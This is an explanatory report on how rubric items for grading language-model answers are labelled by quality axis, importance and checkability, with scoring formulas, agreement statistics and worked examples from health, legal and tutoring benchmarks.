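# Labelling grading-rubric items as verifiable facts or matters of judgment

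## What a rubric item is and what its labels describe

A rubric is a list of separate requirements for grading an answer. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and exams, and researchers now use them to grade large language models' answers to open-ended requests. When a question has a single right answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it. Requests for medical advice or a travel plan have no single right answer, and two good responses may have little wording in common. A rubric lets a grader judge such a response one requirement at a time.

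Rubric grading starts with a prompt (the user's request) and a response (the model's answer). An author writes a rubric for the prompt, which is a set of items, also called criteria, each weighted by importance. A judge then reads the response and marks each item as met or not met. The judge is usually another language model, because human graders are slow and expensive. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,490 tutoring conversations and 15,220 items that subject experts wrote for them, between 3 and 39 per conversation.

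*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls an item atomic when it is a minimal yes-or-no proposition, so the grader never has to judge degree. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software that sends each item to the judge in a separate call, to keep the judge's impression of one quality from affecting its verdict on another. The judge may also return a third verdict, that it cannot assess the item.

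### From verdicts to a score

The usual score is a weighted sum of the verdicts, divided by the sum of the weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the response, and $k$ is the number of items in the rubric. Item $j$ has weight $w_j$ and verdict $c_j(x,\hat{y})$, which is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it does not. The result, $r(x,\hat{y})$, is the share of the available weight that the response earns.

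If a user asks which city is the capital of Canada and what to pack for a January visit, a rubric author might write three items: the response states that the capital is Ottawa (weight 5), advises packing an insulated winter coat (weight 3), and keeps a friendly tone (weight 1). A friendly response that names Ottawa but doesn't mention a coat scores (5 + 1) / (5 + 3 + 1), or 0.67. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a three-item rubric and a thirty-item one.

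The formula must change when a rubric contains pitfall items, which describe errors the response should avoid, with negative weights. Adding the item "recommends summer clothing only", with weight −5, to the Canadian rubric would reduce the sum of the weights to 4, so a flawless response would score 9/4. Srinivasa and colleagues therefore count only the positive weights in the denominator, so that a flawless response scores 1. Rao and Callison-Burch do the same and also limit the score to between 0 and 1, since a response with enough errors would otherwise score below 0.

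Some graders show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating instead of adding up item scores. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. It removes the need to tune weights, but it hides how much each item contributed, as *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, points out.

Rubrics began as a tool for evaluation and spread into training because they offer a way to reward answers that no program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can compute the score by matching a known answer or running tests. For most other requests, developers relied on reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. Gunjal and colleagues write that these models tend to rely on superficial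 features such as length and formatting. When they trained a small model on rubric-based rewards, their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench than a model trained with a judge that simply rated each response from 1 to 10. They also observe that the formula includes the older exact-answer reward as a special case, a rubric with one item ($k = 1$, $w_1 = 1$) in which $c_1$ tests whether the response matches the known answer.

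### Four questions a label can answer

Authors often attach labels to their items, so that a reader of the results can see where a model does well or badly. The labels answer four different questions: what quality the item tests, how much the item matters, whether the prompt asked for it, and how a grader settles it. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSearch*, had experts write 4,014 items for 203 research tasks in Chinese and English, and they record for each item how much it matters, whether the task asked for it, and whether it is objective or subjective. They set out the qualities that the items cover in a separate list. The three Canadian items might carry these labels:

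| Item | Quality axis | Importance tier | Asked for? | Checking label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the capital of Canada is Ottawa | Accuracy | Essential | Explicit | Objective |
| Advises packing an insulated winter coat | Completeness | Important | Implicit | Objective |
| Keeps a friendly tone | Communication | Optional | Implicit | Subjective |

The quality axis describes which kind of quality an item assesses. Wang and colleagues list seven kinds, including factual accuracy, information coverage and presentation. HealthBench has five, and Srinivasa and colleagues include some that apply only to tutoring, such as whether an explanation suits the student's level.

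The importance tier usually determines the weight. In *LifeSearch*, however, the judge receives a label, "must have" or "nice to have", while the score uses a separate number between 0 and 1 that the annotator assigned.

An explicit item repeats a request stated in the prompt, and an implicit item states something a competent reader would infer from the task. The guidelines in *RubricBench* (2026) give the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which calls for rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither. The coat is a borderline case. The user asked what to pack but didn't mention coats, and another author could defend the label "explicit".

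The checking label matters most because readers use it to decide which verdicts to trust. Srinivasa and colleagues call an item objective if it applies an objective standard, such as factual accuracy or the correctness of a step, and subjective if it concerns something like tone or empathy. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish verifiable facts and requirements from judgments that involve subjective preferences.

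The four labels are independent in principle, so a subjective item can be essential, as empathy might be in a reply to a grieving user. But authors tie the labels together in practice. Under the *LifeSearch* guidelines, annotators should prefer objective items and keep unavoidable subjective ones for optional aspects of the answer. Comparing objective with subjective items in such a data set therefore also means, to some extent, comparing important items with unimportant ones.

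### The author's question and the grader's question

To grade the item "States that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", a judge only has to check whether the response names Ottawa as the capital. It needs no knowledge of Canada, because the item gives the answer. If the item were "States the correct capital of Canada", the judge would have to supply the answer, and a judge that mistook Toronto for the capital would fail correct responses and pass those that named Toronto. Both items belong under accuracy, and most authors would label both objective, even though only the second tests the judge's knowledge.

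The writer of each rubric item must decide whether it sets the right standard for the prompt, and the grader must decide whether the response meets the item as written. Guidelines for writing items aim to shift as much of the difficulty as possible from the grader to the writer. Wang and colleagues tell their annotators to put a product's verified price into the item so that the judge doesn't have to look it up online. Gunjal and colleagues ask for self-contained items, which a grader can apply without outside context or specialist knowledge.

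One of their medical rubrics shows how different the two questions can be. The prompt describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer advises a cautious partial correction of about 150. An essential rubric item therefore requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. Choosing that figure takes clinical judgment, and a physician might well dispute it, but a grader needs almost no judgment to check whether a response recommends it, beyond deciding how close to 150 counts as "about 150".

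An item can be hard to grade even when few people would dispute its requirement. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" as an example of a failed item because it gives the grader no standard for judging clarity or detail. The guide uses a separate term, "ungrounded", for items whose requirement could be made precise but that leave out the expected answer or the permitted tolerance. "States the correct capital of Canada" is ungrounded because the requirement is factual but the answer is missing, and adding "Ottawa" fixes it.

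*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how removing the rubric author's work affects grading. Six judge configurations graded answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations under three conditions: with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. Lin measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

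The details fit the distinction between the two questions. On a mathematics question and a civics question whose answers the judges could work out for themselves, they separated good responses from bad ones as well as before. On questions that a judge could check only against the key, the spread of scores across responses shrank to about a third of its earlier size. In Lin's words, "grading turns back into answering". The experiment was small, had no human graders, and used examination questions that mostly carry several score levels instead of yes-or-no items. Lin also did not test removing only the official answer while keeping the criteria. Still, the size of the drop suggests that a factual item is easy to grade in large part because it contains the fact.

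### Checkability

In this report, an item's checkability is how reliably independent graders, given the response and the item's text, reach the same correct verdict on whether the response satisfies the item. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial tasks, similarly defines an item as "objective" if a majority of readers should agree on whether a given response satisfies it. Checkability differs from being about a fact, which is closer to what the labels in *TutorBench* and *LifeSearch* describe.

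"Correct" here means correct for the item as written. If an author wrote "States that the capital of Canada is Toronto", the item would be highly checkable but worthless, because graders would agree almost perfectly and would fail every accurate response.

Flaws in real rubrics are less obvious. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes an invented task in which a user asks for a column of totals on one sheet of a workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric requires a column labelled Total, a correct sum in each row, and no modification of any other sheet. A response that pastes in the sums as fixed numbers passes just as well as one that writes formulas, although only the formulas will update when the user changes a figure, so the rubric's author may have set too low a standard. Another response writes the formulas correctly but restyles a header on a different sheet, and the grader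 must decide whether a change of style counts as a modification because the wording is unclear. All three items look clear at first, and a reader could easily miss both problems until responses that differ in these ways turn up.

To measure the agreement part of checkability, researchers have two graders mark the same responses and count how often the verdicts coincide. The raw percentage flatters them, since two graders who marked items at random would sometimes coincide too. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

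$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical case that applies directly to rubric items. Two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Both call 6 abnormal and 11 normal, and they disagree on 3, so $p_o$ is 17/20, or 0.85. One obstetrician labels 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other labels 45% abnormal. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and on "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, for a total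 of 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

The correction for chance can be large. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models judge the same research reports item by item, the judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53. The correction is larger when nearly all responses meet an item. Suppose two graders each mark 18 of 20 responses as met and agree on 18 of the 20 verdicts. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is 0.44, well below the obstetricians' kappa even though the raw agreement is higher. A difference in kappa between two groups of items may therefore reflect how often responses meet the items as well as how hard the items are to grade.

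Checkability also requires correct verdicts, which kappa doesn't measure, since graders can agree on a wrong one. Wang and colleagues had two or three experts grade each of 20 reports, for a total of 402 items. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.715, and the experts settled their 65 disagreements by discussion. The researchers tested 11 judge configurations three times each against the agreed verdicts. The most consistent, Gemini 3.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99.0% of the items but matched the experts on only 75.6%.

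## Choosing labels for the quality an item tests

An author who labels rubric items by the quality each one tests has to choose a set of axes and decide what each axis covers. The main published sets have five to eight axes. Nearly all include factual correctness and instruction following, but they differ in how they treat missing information, uncertainty and tone, so the same item can fall under different axes in different benchmarks.

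### The five HealthBench axes

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how models handle health conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 items written by physicians, and each item carries one of five axes. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, tested their own company's medical assistant on the benchmark and describe the axes roughly as follows:

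- Accuracy: the response is factually correct, fits current clinical knowledge, and signals uncertainty where the evidence is unclear or changing.
- Completeness: the response includes all the essential information, such as key steps, risks and next actions.
- Context awareness: the response takes account of the user's role, region and earlier messages, and asks clarifying questions when necessary.
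- Communication quality: the response is clear, well structured, and technical to a degree that suits the intended reader.
- Instruction following: the response does what the user asked, for example by using a certain format, without compromising medical safety.

HealthBench also sorts its conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals, global health and responding under uncertainty. A theme describes the whole conversation, while an axis describes a single item, so a conversation about an emergency can have items on all five axes. Themes and axes are easy to confuse because their names can overlap. "Context seeking" is a theme, but Ravichandran and colleagues use the same name for the context awareness axis in their table of results.

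Some axes have far more items than others. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan and kept the original axis labels. Of its 1,021 labelled items, 442 concern completeness, 301 accuracy, 162 context awareness, 75 communication quality and 41 instruction following. Nearly three quarters of the items therefore test whether content is present or correct, though the conversations are not a random sample of HealthBench.

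### How other benchmarks divide quality

Srinivasa and colleagues use eight dimensions for tutoring. Six can apply to any conversation: instruction following, truthfulness, conciseness and relevance, style and tone, calibration to the student's level, and calibration to the student's emotions. The other two, visual perception and visual reasoning, apply only when the student sends an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. Perception items test whether the model reads the image correctly, and reasoning items test whether it draws the right conclusions from the image.

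The paper's truthfulness label covers what the response says and does not penalize omissions. The paper describes it as the model's "precision", meaning how much of what it says is correct. A tutor who makes one true statement and stops has perfect precision, even if the student needed five more. None of the eight dimensions covers completeness, so an item that requires a particular step or fact has to be classified elsewhere. A separate set of tags for tutoring skills, such as asking guiding questions or including examples, covers some of these items.

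The wording of an item can undermine this definition. A response fails the item "States that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" if it names Toronto or if it never mentions the capital. If the item carries an accuracy label, both responses lose accuracy points, although only the first contains an error. To separate the two faults, an author can write a completeness item, "names a capital for Canada", and a pitfall item under accuracy, "names a city other than Ottawa as the capital". The response that omits the capital then fails only the completeness item, and the response that names Toronto triggers only the pitfall.

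*PRBench* has seven categories for finance and eight for law. Four appear in both: practical utility (concrete guidance such as next steps or checklists), handling uncertainty, supplemental insight (relevant information beyond the main question), and instruction following. The finance set adds financial accuracy, disclosure of financial and regulatory risks, and "process transparency and auditability" (showing formulas and reasoning so that another professional can reproduce the answer). The law set adds legal accuracy, application of the law to the facts, procedural correctness, and disclosure of risks and ethical limits.

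The legal categories split much of what would count as accuracy in HealthBench into separate labels. In one rubric, a New Hampshire man faces a felony wiretapping charge for recording a police officer from his driveway. Under legal accuracy, the response must explain that the state's law protects a spoken conversation only if the speaker reasonably believes that nobody will intercept it. Under application of the law to the facts, it must add that this officer could not reasonably have believed that. A response that explains the statute but fails to apply it would pass the first item and fail the second, and the labels would not show this difference if both items were labelled accuracy.

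Legal accuracy also includes some completeness, since its definition covers whether the statement of the law is "applicable, correct, and complete". If a response states a rule correctly but leaves out the main exception, that is a fault of legal accuracy in *PRBench*. In HealthBench it would more naturally count as incompleteness, and under the tutoring definition of truthfulness it would not count at all.

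Wang and colleagues illustrate their seven dimensions with items about two fictional subscription plans:

| Dimension | The response should... |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | Recommend either Plan A or Plan B |
| Information coverage | Report the monthly fees of both plans |
| Factual accuracy | State that Plan A cost $20 a month as of 30 June 2026 |
| Evidence and citation quality | Name Plan A's official pricing page as the source of the fee |
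| Reasoning and analysis | Explain how the lower fee supports choosing Plan A on a $25 budget |
| Task success | Conclude that Plan A fits the $25 budget |
| Presentation | Compare the plans in a table |

All of these items are fairly easy to check, even the one on reasoning. The coverage item leaves out the prices, so a report with a wrong fee for Plan A could pass it but fail the accuracy item. Presentation includes only the structure and format the user requested, so tone has no dimension of its own. Presentation also overlaps with instruction following, because a request for a table is an instruction.

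*RubricBench*, which covers general chat, coding, science and safety, uses five broader labels: reasoning, content, expression, alignment and safety. HealthBench has no safety axis. Its definition of completeness mentions risks, and its definition of instruction following mentions medical safety, so anyone who wants a safety score has to collect items from several axes.

The same fault can therefore receive quite different labels:

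| Fault in the response | HealthBench | TutorBench | PRBench | LifeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States something false | Accuracy | Truthfulness | Financial or legal accuracy | Factual accuracy |
| Omits a fact the user needs | Completeness | No dedicated label | Depends on the fact | Information coverage |
| Sounds certain when the facts are unclear | Accuracy | No dedicated label | Handling uncertainty | No dedicated label |
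| Is too technical for the reader | Communication quality or context awareness | Student-level calibration | Instruction following | No dedicated label |
| Ignores a request for a table | Instruction following | Instruction following | Instruction following | Presentation or instruction following |

A specialized set of labels suits a developer who wants to know which professional skill a model lacks. A general set makes results easier to compare across subjects, but only if the labels share definitions as well as names. For example, one benchmark may include omissions in its "accuracy" score while another counts them separately.

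### Easy and hard items on the same axis

Each of the five HealthBench axes includes some items that a grader can settle by looking for a phrase and others that take judgment. The name of an axis therefore doesn't show how easily a grader can check its items, even though accuracy sounds objective and communication sounds subjective.

Accuracy items are easy to check when they state the expected answer. One HealthBench user asks for a yes-or-no confirmation that an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines, and the grader only has to check whether the response says that it does not. But accuracy also includes signalling uncertainty. Another user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. Ravichandran and colleagues quote an item for this conversation that requires "appropriate hedging or conditional responses for uncertain areas". The grader has to decide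 which parts of the answer are uncertain and how much hedging would avoid misleading the user without making the answer useless.

Testing completeness often means checking whether a response includes a named fact, even though completeness sounds like an overall judgment. In a conversation about a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed that will not stop, one item checks only whether the response mentions fluid resuscitation (giving fluids to restore blood pressure). Another requires the response to tell the user, in its first one or two sentences, to call for help. A similar item, for a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis, requires the emergency referral to appear "early and clearly". Both items are meant to get the patient help quickly, but their wording makes the haemophilia item easier to check. A grader can look for the instruction in the first two sentences, whereas two graders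 of the tuberculosis item could disagree about whether the third paragraph is early.

When an item tests context awareness, a grader can easily see whether the response asks a particular question, such as whether the user is pregnant, but judging whether the response adapts well to the reader is much harder. The tuberculosis rubric requires the response to be relevant and not seek unnecessary context, so the grader has to decide which questions a clinician in that situation would need to ask.

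Items about communication quality range from word limits, which a program can check, to tone, which requires judgment. Hisada and colleagues found an unfinished HealthBench item that penalized a response if it "Uses heavily technical terms like." They changed it to "uses overly technical terms", but the grader must still decide what is too technical for someone who asked whether to do squats every day. A list of terms to avoid would make the item easier to check, but it might miss others that are just as obscure.

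Instruction following is easy to check when the instruction is precise. For example, a user who asked about a herbal mix wanted a simple yes or no, and a grader can see whether the response begins with one. If an item says only that the response follows the "format and task requirements", the grader has to work out those requirements from the prompt.

The table below gives one easy and one harder item for each axis. "Axis inferred" means the item is published, but its place in the table is inferred from the definitions of the axes.

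| Axis | Item | Checking | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | States that the herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines | Easy | Hisada and colleagues; axis inferred |
| Accuracy | Hedges appropriately where the answer is uncertain | Takes judgment | Ravichandran and colleagues; axis inferred |
| Completeness | Mentions fluid resuscitation | Easy | Ravichandran and colleagues; axis inferred |
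| Completeness | Gives the emergency referral early and clearly | Takes judgment | Ravichandran and colleagues |
| Context awareness | Asks whether the user is pregnant | Easy | Invented |
| Context awareness | Is relevant and does not seek unnecessary context | Takes judgment | Ravichandran and colleagues |
| Communication quality | Has no more than 150 words | Easy | Invented |
| Communication quality | Uses overly technical terms (pitfall) | Takes judgment | Hisada and colleagues; axis inferred |
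| Instruction following | Begins with "yes" or "no", as the user asked | Easy | Invented |
| Instruction following | Follows the format and task requirements | Takes judgment | Ravichandran and colleagues |

Professional categories show the same range. In a *PRBench* rubric about a bank's cash reserves, the item under "Handling uncertainty" lists seven assumptions and requires the response to state at least five. The grader only has to count, even though the category sounds like a matter of judgment. This makes grading easier, but a response that handles uncertainty well by stating other, equally sensible assumptions gets no credit.

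An axis label alone is a poor guide to which verdicts deserve trust. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that adding the benchmark's axis, theme and category labels to a statistical model barely changed the unexplained variation in physicians' verdicts.

### Items that fit more than one axis

Items about omitted warnings are particularly hard to classify. In one HealthBench conversation, a breastfeeding woman with postpartum depression asks when to take her antidepressant, sertraline, so that she feels less groggy. The rubric deducts 10 points if the response recommends changing her dosing schedule without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first. An author could file this item under accuracy, because the advice is unsafe without the warning. Completeness would also fit, because adding the warning might make the advice acceptable.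 So would context awareness, because the danger depends on what she has said about her condition and medication.

HealthBench allows only one axis per item, so the item writer's choice of axis determines which axis score a deduction lowers. The total score is the same either way. A model that often omits warnings could look inaccurate in one benchmark and incomplete in another if they label the omission differently.

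Some published labels are open to question for similar reasons. Ravichandran and colleagues list "Factually correct and safe, complete response" under accuracy, although the item also requires completeness. The tuberculosis item about an early and clear referral is listed under completeness, but a response that leaves the referral until its last paragraph is complete but badly organized.

Authors can settle many of these cases by imagining a response that fails the item. If the response says something false, the item belongs under accuracy. If everything it says is true but something is missing, the item belongs under completeness. If the advice would suit most people but not this user, context awareness fits better. If the right content is there but hard to find or understand, the item belongs under communication. When very different responses would fail the same item, as with the capital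 of Canada, the author may need to split it. The sertraline item remains difficult under this rule because advice to split a dose may be neither plainly false nor suitable for most patients.

Context awareness is also a misleading name for anyone looking for context-dependent items, whose right standard varies with place, time or reader. Hisada and colleagues identified 335 items they had adapted specifically to Japanese health care, for example by changing emergency numbers, drugs or guidelines. Only 42 of them were labelled context awareness, while 109 were under accuracy and 173 under completeness. This is because context awareness is defined as testing whether the model picks up on cues in the conversation, whereas the right ambulance number is a fact that differs between countries.

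Disputes over the labels of single items matter less when a score combines hundreds of items. When Hisada and colleagues had a language model assign the axes again, their main conclusions about the models did not change. Such disputes matter more when the labels determine the weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed RubricsTree, a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no health items arranged in a tree. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it. If one of two main branches holds two items and the other holds ten, each item on the smaller branch has a weight of 1/4 and each item on the larger one has a weight of 1/20. Moving an item to another branch can therefore change its influence on the score as well as its label.

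### Reading the score for one axis

The simplest way to compute a score for one axis is to apply the usual formula only to the items with that label. This fails when all of a prompt's items on an axis are pitfalls, because the sum of the positive weights is then zero. *PRBench* therefore uses a different formula for its category scores:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j - N}{P - N}$$

Here $P$ is the sum of the positive weights in the category, and $N$ is the sum of the negative weights, or 0 if there are none. As before, $w_j$ and $c_j$ are the weights and verdicts. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

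Suppose a category for packing advice contains two items from the Canadian example: recommending an insulated coat (weight 3) and recommending summer clothing only (weight −5). Then $P$ is 3 and $N$ is −5. A response that recommends the coat scores (3 + 5) / 8, or 1, and one that recommends only summer clothing scores (−5 + 5) / 8, or 0. A response that says nothing about packing scores 5/8, or 0.63, although the usual formula would give it 0. Saying nothing therefore scores higher in categories with heavy penalties. According to *PRBench*, such penalties are likely to be larger in its accuracy categories than in supplemental insight, so a model that scores higher on accuracy than on supplemental insight is not necessarily better at accuracy.

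Comparing different models on the same axis is safer, and axes are most useful for this. When Srinivasa and colleagues tested models in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored almost the same overall (55.7% and 55.3%). But Gemini did much better at recognizing students' emotions and using a suitable style, while GPT-5 was among the strongest on truthfulness and on adjusting to the student's level. These differences would matter to a school choosing a tutor or a developer deciding what to train next.

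Hisada and colleagues found larger differences among 18 models. They used Kendall's tau to compare the models' ranking on each axis with their overall ranking. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It was between 0.71 and 0.78 for accuracy, completeness and context awareness, but only 0.33 for communication quality and 0.18 for instruction following. GPT-6-Luna scored highest on communication and came fifth overall. Gemma 4 31B scored highest on instruction following, at 0.82, but only 0.42 overall.

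This pattern arises partly because accuracy and completeness account for most of the items and so largely determine the overall ranking. The instruction-following scores are based on 41 items, and 16 of the 18 models scored between 0.66 and 0.77 on them, so changing a few verdicts could reorder the models on this quality. Still, the comparison shows that a model's overall score is a poor indicator of how well it communicates.

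Separate scores for each axis can also show which qualities a change in training improved, which an overall score can't. Hisada and colleagues compared two versions of a small Japanese model, LLM-jp-4 8B, one of which reasons before it answers. The reasoning version met 19 percentage points more of the completeness items and about 10 points more of the accuracy and context awareness items, but it did no better on communication or instruction following.

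However, a low score on an axis does not show what caused it. The share of completeness items met was 25 percentage points lower for LLM-jp 4.1 8B, the next version of the model, than for the reasoning version of LLM-jp-4. Its responses were also much shorter, with a median of 1,060 characters instead of 4,434, and Hisada and colleagues think this brevity is the more likely explanation. The newer model may have left out facts that it could have given in a longer answer. Some users would prefer the shorter answers, but a completeness score gives no credit for brevity.

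Scores on different axes are hard to compare because they come from different items. The 18 models averaged 0.72 on instruction following and 0.38 on context awareness. This could mean that models are bad at picking up on context, or that physicians wrote harder items for that axis. Srinivasa and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of five models scored below 50%, so low scores also partly reflect the choice of prompts.

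Readers can also easily mistake a high score on one axis for a good response. Chen, Cui and Cao (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support*, tested a system that looks up pages of eye-care guidelines before it answers. On difficult HealthBench conversations, it scored 0.66 for accuracy but only 0.39 overall. It outscored GPT-5.2 on both measures, but someone who saw only the accuracy score would badly overestimate how much of the rubrics it satisfied.

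Even accuracy depends on the standard the author wrote into the items. When Hisada and colleagues replaced machine-translated conversations and rubrics with versions adapted to Japan, the average accuracy score of the same 18 models rose by 0.06, and three of the five commercial models gained 0.11 or more.

An axis can also be too broad to show where a model is weak. *PRBench* further grouped its items by the capability they require. On a cluster of legal items about corporate and international tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. A developer who looked only at the legal accuracy score would not learn that Grok 4 was weak on tax law.

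## Deciding how an item can be settled

Published labels for how an item can be checked have similar names, such as objective and subjective or verifiable and fuzzy, but different definitions. Some definitions are based on the item's subject matter, and others on whether readers would agree, the mechanism that produces the verdict, or the expertise the grader needs. Under all of these definitions, "States that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is easy to settle, but many other items are classified differently, so an item that is objective in one data set may be subjective or fuzzy in another.

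### Labels based on subject matter

Srinivasa et al. and Wang et al. label an item by its subject matter, treating correctness as objective and tone and preferences as subjective. Most of the tutoring items that Srinivasa et al. collected are both objective and explicit, which is unsurprising for school exercises in science and mathematics.

This definition is easy to apply because the author needs only the item itself, without any responses or a second grader. But it groups items that are easy to grade with others that are much harder. In one task from Wang and colleagues, a user is comparing two American universities and wants to see their tuition fees and the range of SAT scores (a university admission test) among admitted students. Both of these items carry the label "objective":

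- The response calculates the midpoint of the SAT range as the mean of the 25th and 75th percentiles, and states this rule.
- The response gives priority to official data, and marks figures from two college-advice websites as "backup" where official data is missing.

A grader can check the midpoint with a calculator. For the other item, the grader can see whether the word "backup" appears. Whether the official figures were really missing is also a matter of fact, but the item doesn't give the answer, so the grader would have to look for the figures.

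An item in another task, about a software project, requires all the information in the response to date from 20 July 2026 or earlier. One response gave 21 August as the date of its figures, so the judge could fail it immediately. If a response gives no dates, the grader has to find out when each figure was true.

Wang and colleagues also show the label to the judge, with a note that "objective" means a verifiable fact and "subjective" means a subjective judgment. The label could affect the verdicts. For example, a judge might be more lenient on an item labelled subjective. Grading the same responses with and without the label would show whether this happens.

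### Labels based on expected agreement

*PRBench* requires every item to be objective, meaning that a majority of readers should agree on the verdict, rather than sorting items into objective and subjective ones. This is the closest of the definitions to checkability because it concerns the verdict rather than the topic. An item about tone could qualify if it were as plain as "Does not insult the user".

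Taken literally, the condition is too weak. If five people each answer yes or no, at least three must give the same answer, so a majority agrees about every item. The condition is presumably meant to require a large majority, but the definition sets no threshold.

Agreement between graders also depends on the response. Suppose an item requires advice to pack an insulated winter coat. Graders would agree that "take a down parka" passes and that a response with no packing advice fails, but they might disagree about "bring your warmest layers". A rubric author who imagines only clear cases will expect more agreement than graders reach on real responses.

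*PRBench* enforced its standards with an automated check of the items' wording and a manual review of a random sample. Independent experts then marked whether they agreed with each item, and they and the item writers agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the items. This is good evidence that the items set the right standard, but weaker evidence that graders would agree on whether a response meets it. Two lawyers could agree that a response should adequately explain the risks of a settlement, but disagree about whether a particular response does.

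### Labels based on the mechanism

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model to answer questions about images. They label a rubric item verifiable if its relevant content can be extracted from the response and matched to a known target by a program, and fuzzy otherwise. The label determines whether a program or a language model grades the item.

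Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a timetable and asks when the last train leaves. The target is 18:15. A language model first extracts the departure time from the response. The model isn't given the target, because it might copy that instead of reporting what the response says. A program then compares the extracted time with 18:15. Other programs in the collection compare words, lists, mathematical expressions and positions in an image.

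The tag would be easy to abuse. A rubric author could write an item that asks whether the response is right about a man's clothing and position in the picture, and set the target to "true". The language model would then make the whole judgment, and the program would only compare the model's answer with the target. Yu and colleagues forbid this, and allow a program to check only a value that comes from the response itself.

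The instructions for writing rubrics require every item, even a fuzzy one, to rest on facts in the image or on logical truths, so "fuzzy" does not mean "subjective" here. A typical fuzzy item tests whether the response means the same as a reference answer, even if the wording differs. The judge sees the reference and gives no credit, half credit or full credit. The subject matter is objective, but a program cannot settle the item by matching values.

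A verifiable item can still be graded incorrectly, because a language model extracts the answer from the response. If a response first gives the train's departure time as 17:45 and later corrects it to 18:15, the model has to decide which time is the answer. The label means only that the final comparison involves no judgment.

A label based on how an item is checked also depends on the available tools. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats an item as verifiable if a program can check it on a single response, as it can with word counts and format rules. A word count fits this definition better than the one based on extraction, because it is not a value stated in the response. For qualities such as helpfulness and creativity, a judge compares two responses on each criterion, with scores from −2 to 2. The judge only has to decide which of two stories is more creative,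 not whether either is creative enough. This works for ranking responses, but an ordinary rubric item still needs a threshold, because each response must either meet the item or not.

### Labels based on expertise

Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Exposía*, published research proposals from a university computer science course, together with the instructors' grades on 36 criteria. Two of the paper's authors assigned each criterion one of three levels according to what a grader needs to know:

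| Level | What the grader needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | No academic or expert knowledge | The student used the required template; the main sections take up at most three pages |
| Academic | General understanding of clear, coherent academic writing | Language quality; an opening that suits the topic |
| Expert | Knowledge of the discipline's standards | A precise research question; a relevant theoretical framework |

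The paper describes the formal level as "largely objective", and a program could settle both formal examples in the table. A separate set of 24 criteria for grading the students' reviews of each other's proposals contains no formal items.

One student's draft shows why an expert criterion can be hard to settle. The draft, about the use of AI in cancer research, described broad goals but had no distinct research question. The grading guide gives 0 points if there is no research question, 1 if there is one with weaknesses such as vague wording, and 2 if it is clear and precise. One instructor gave the draft 0 and another gave it 1. Both noticed the same fault but disagreed about whether a vague direction counts as a weak question or as none. Language models disagreed even more. GPT-5.2 gave 0, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 1 and Llama 3.3 gave 2.

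An item can require expertise to grade even when specialists agree completely on the answer. The item's author can remove that requirement by writing the expert knowledge into the item, as in the medical rubric that specified the dose of sodium bicarbonate. Zyska and colleagues couldn't do this because they used the same criteria for every proposal, whatever its topic. A criterion that has to fit both a study of teaching software and a study of cancer can't specify the right theoretical framework for either, so the grader has to know it.

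### Hard rules and principles

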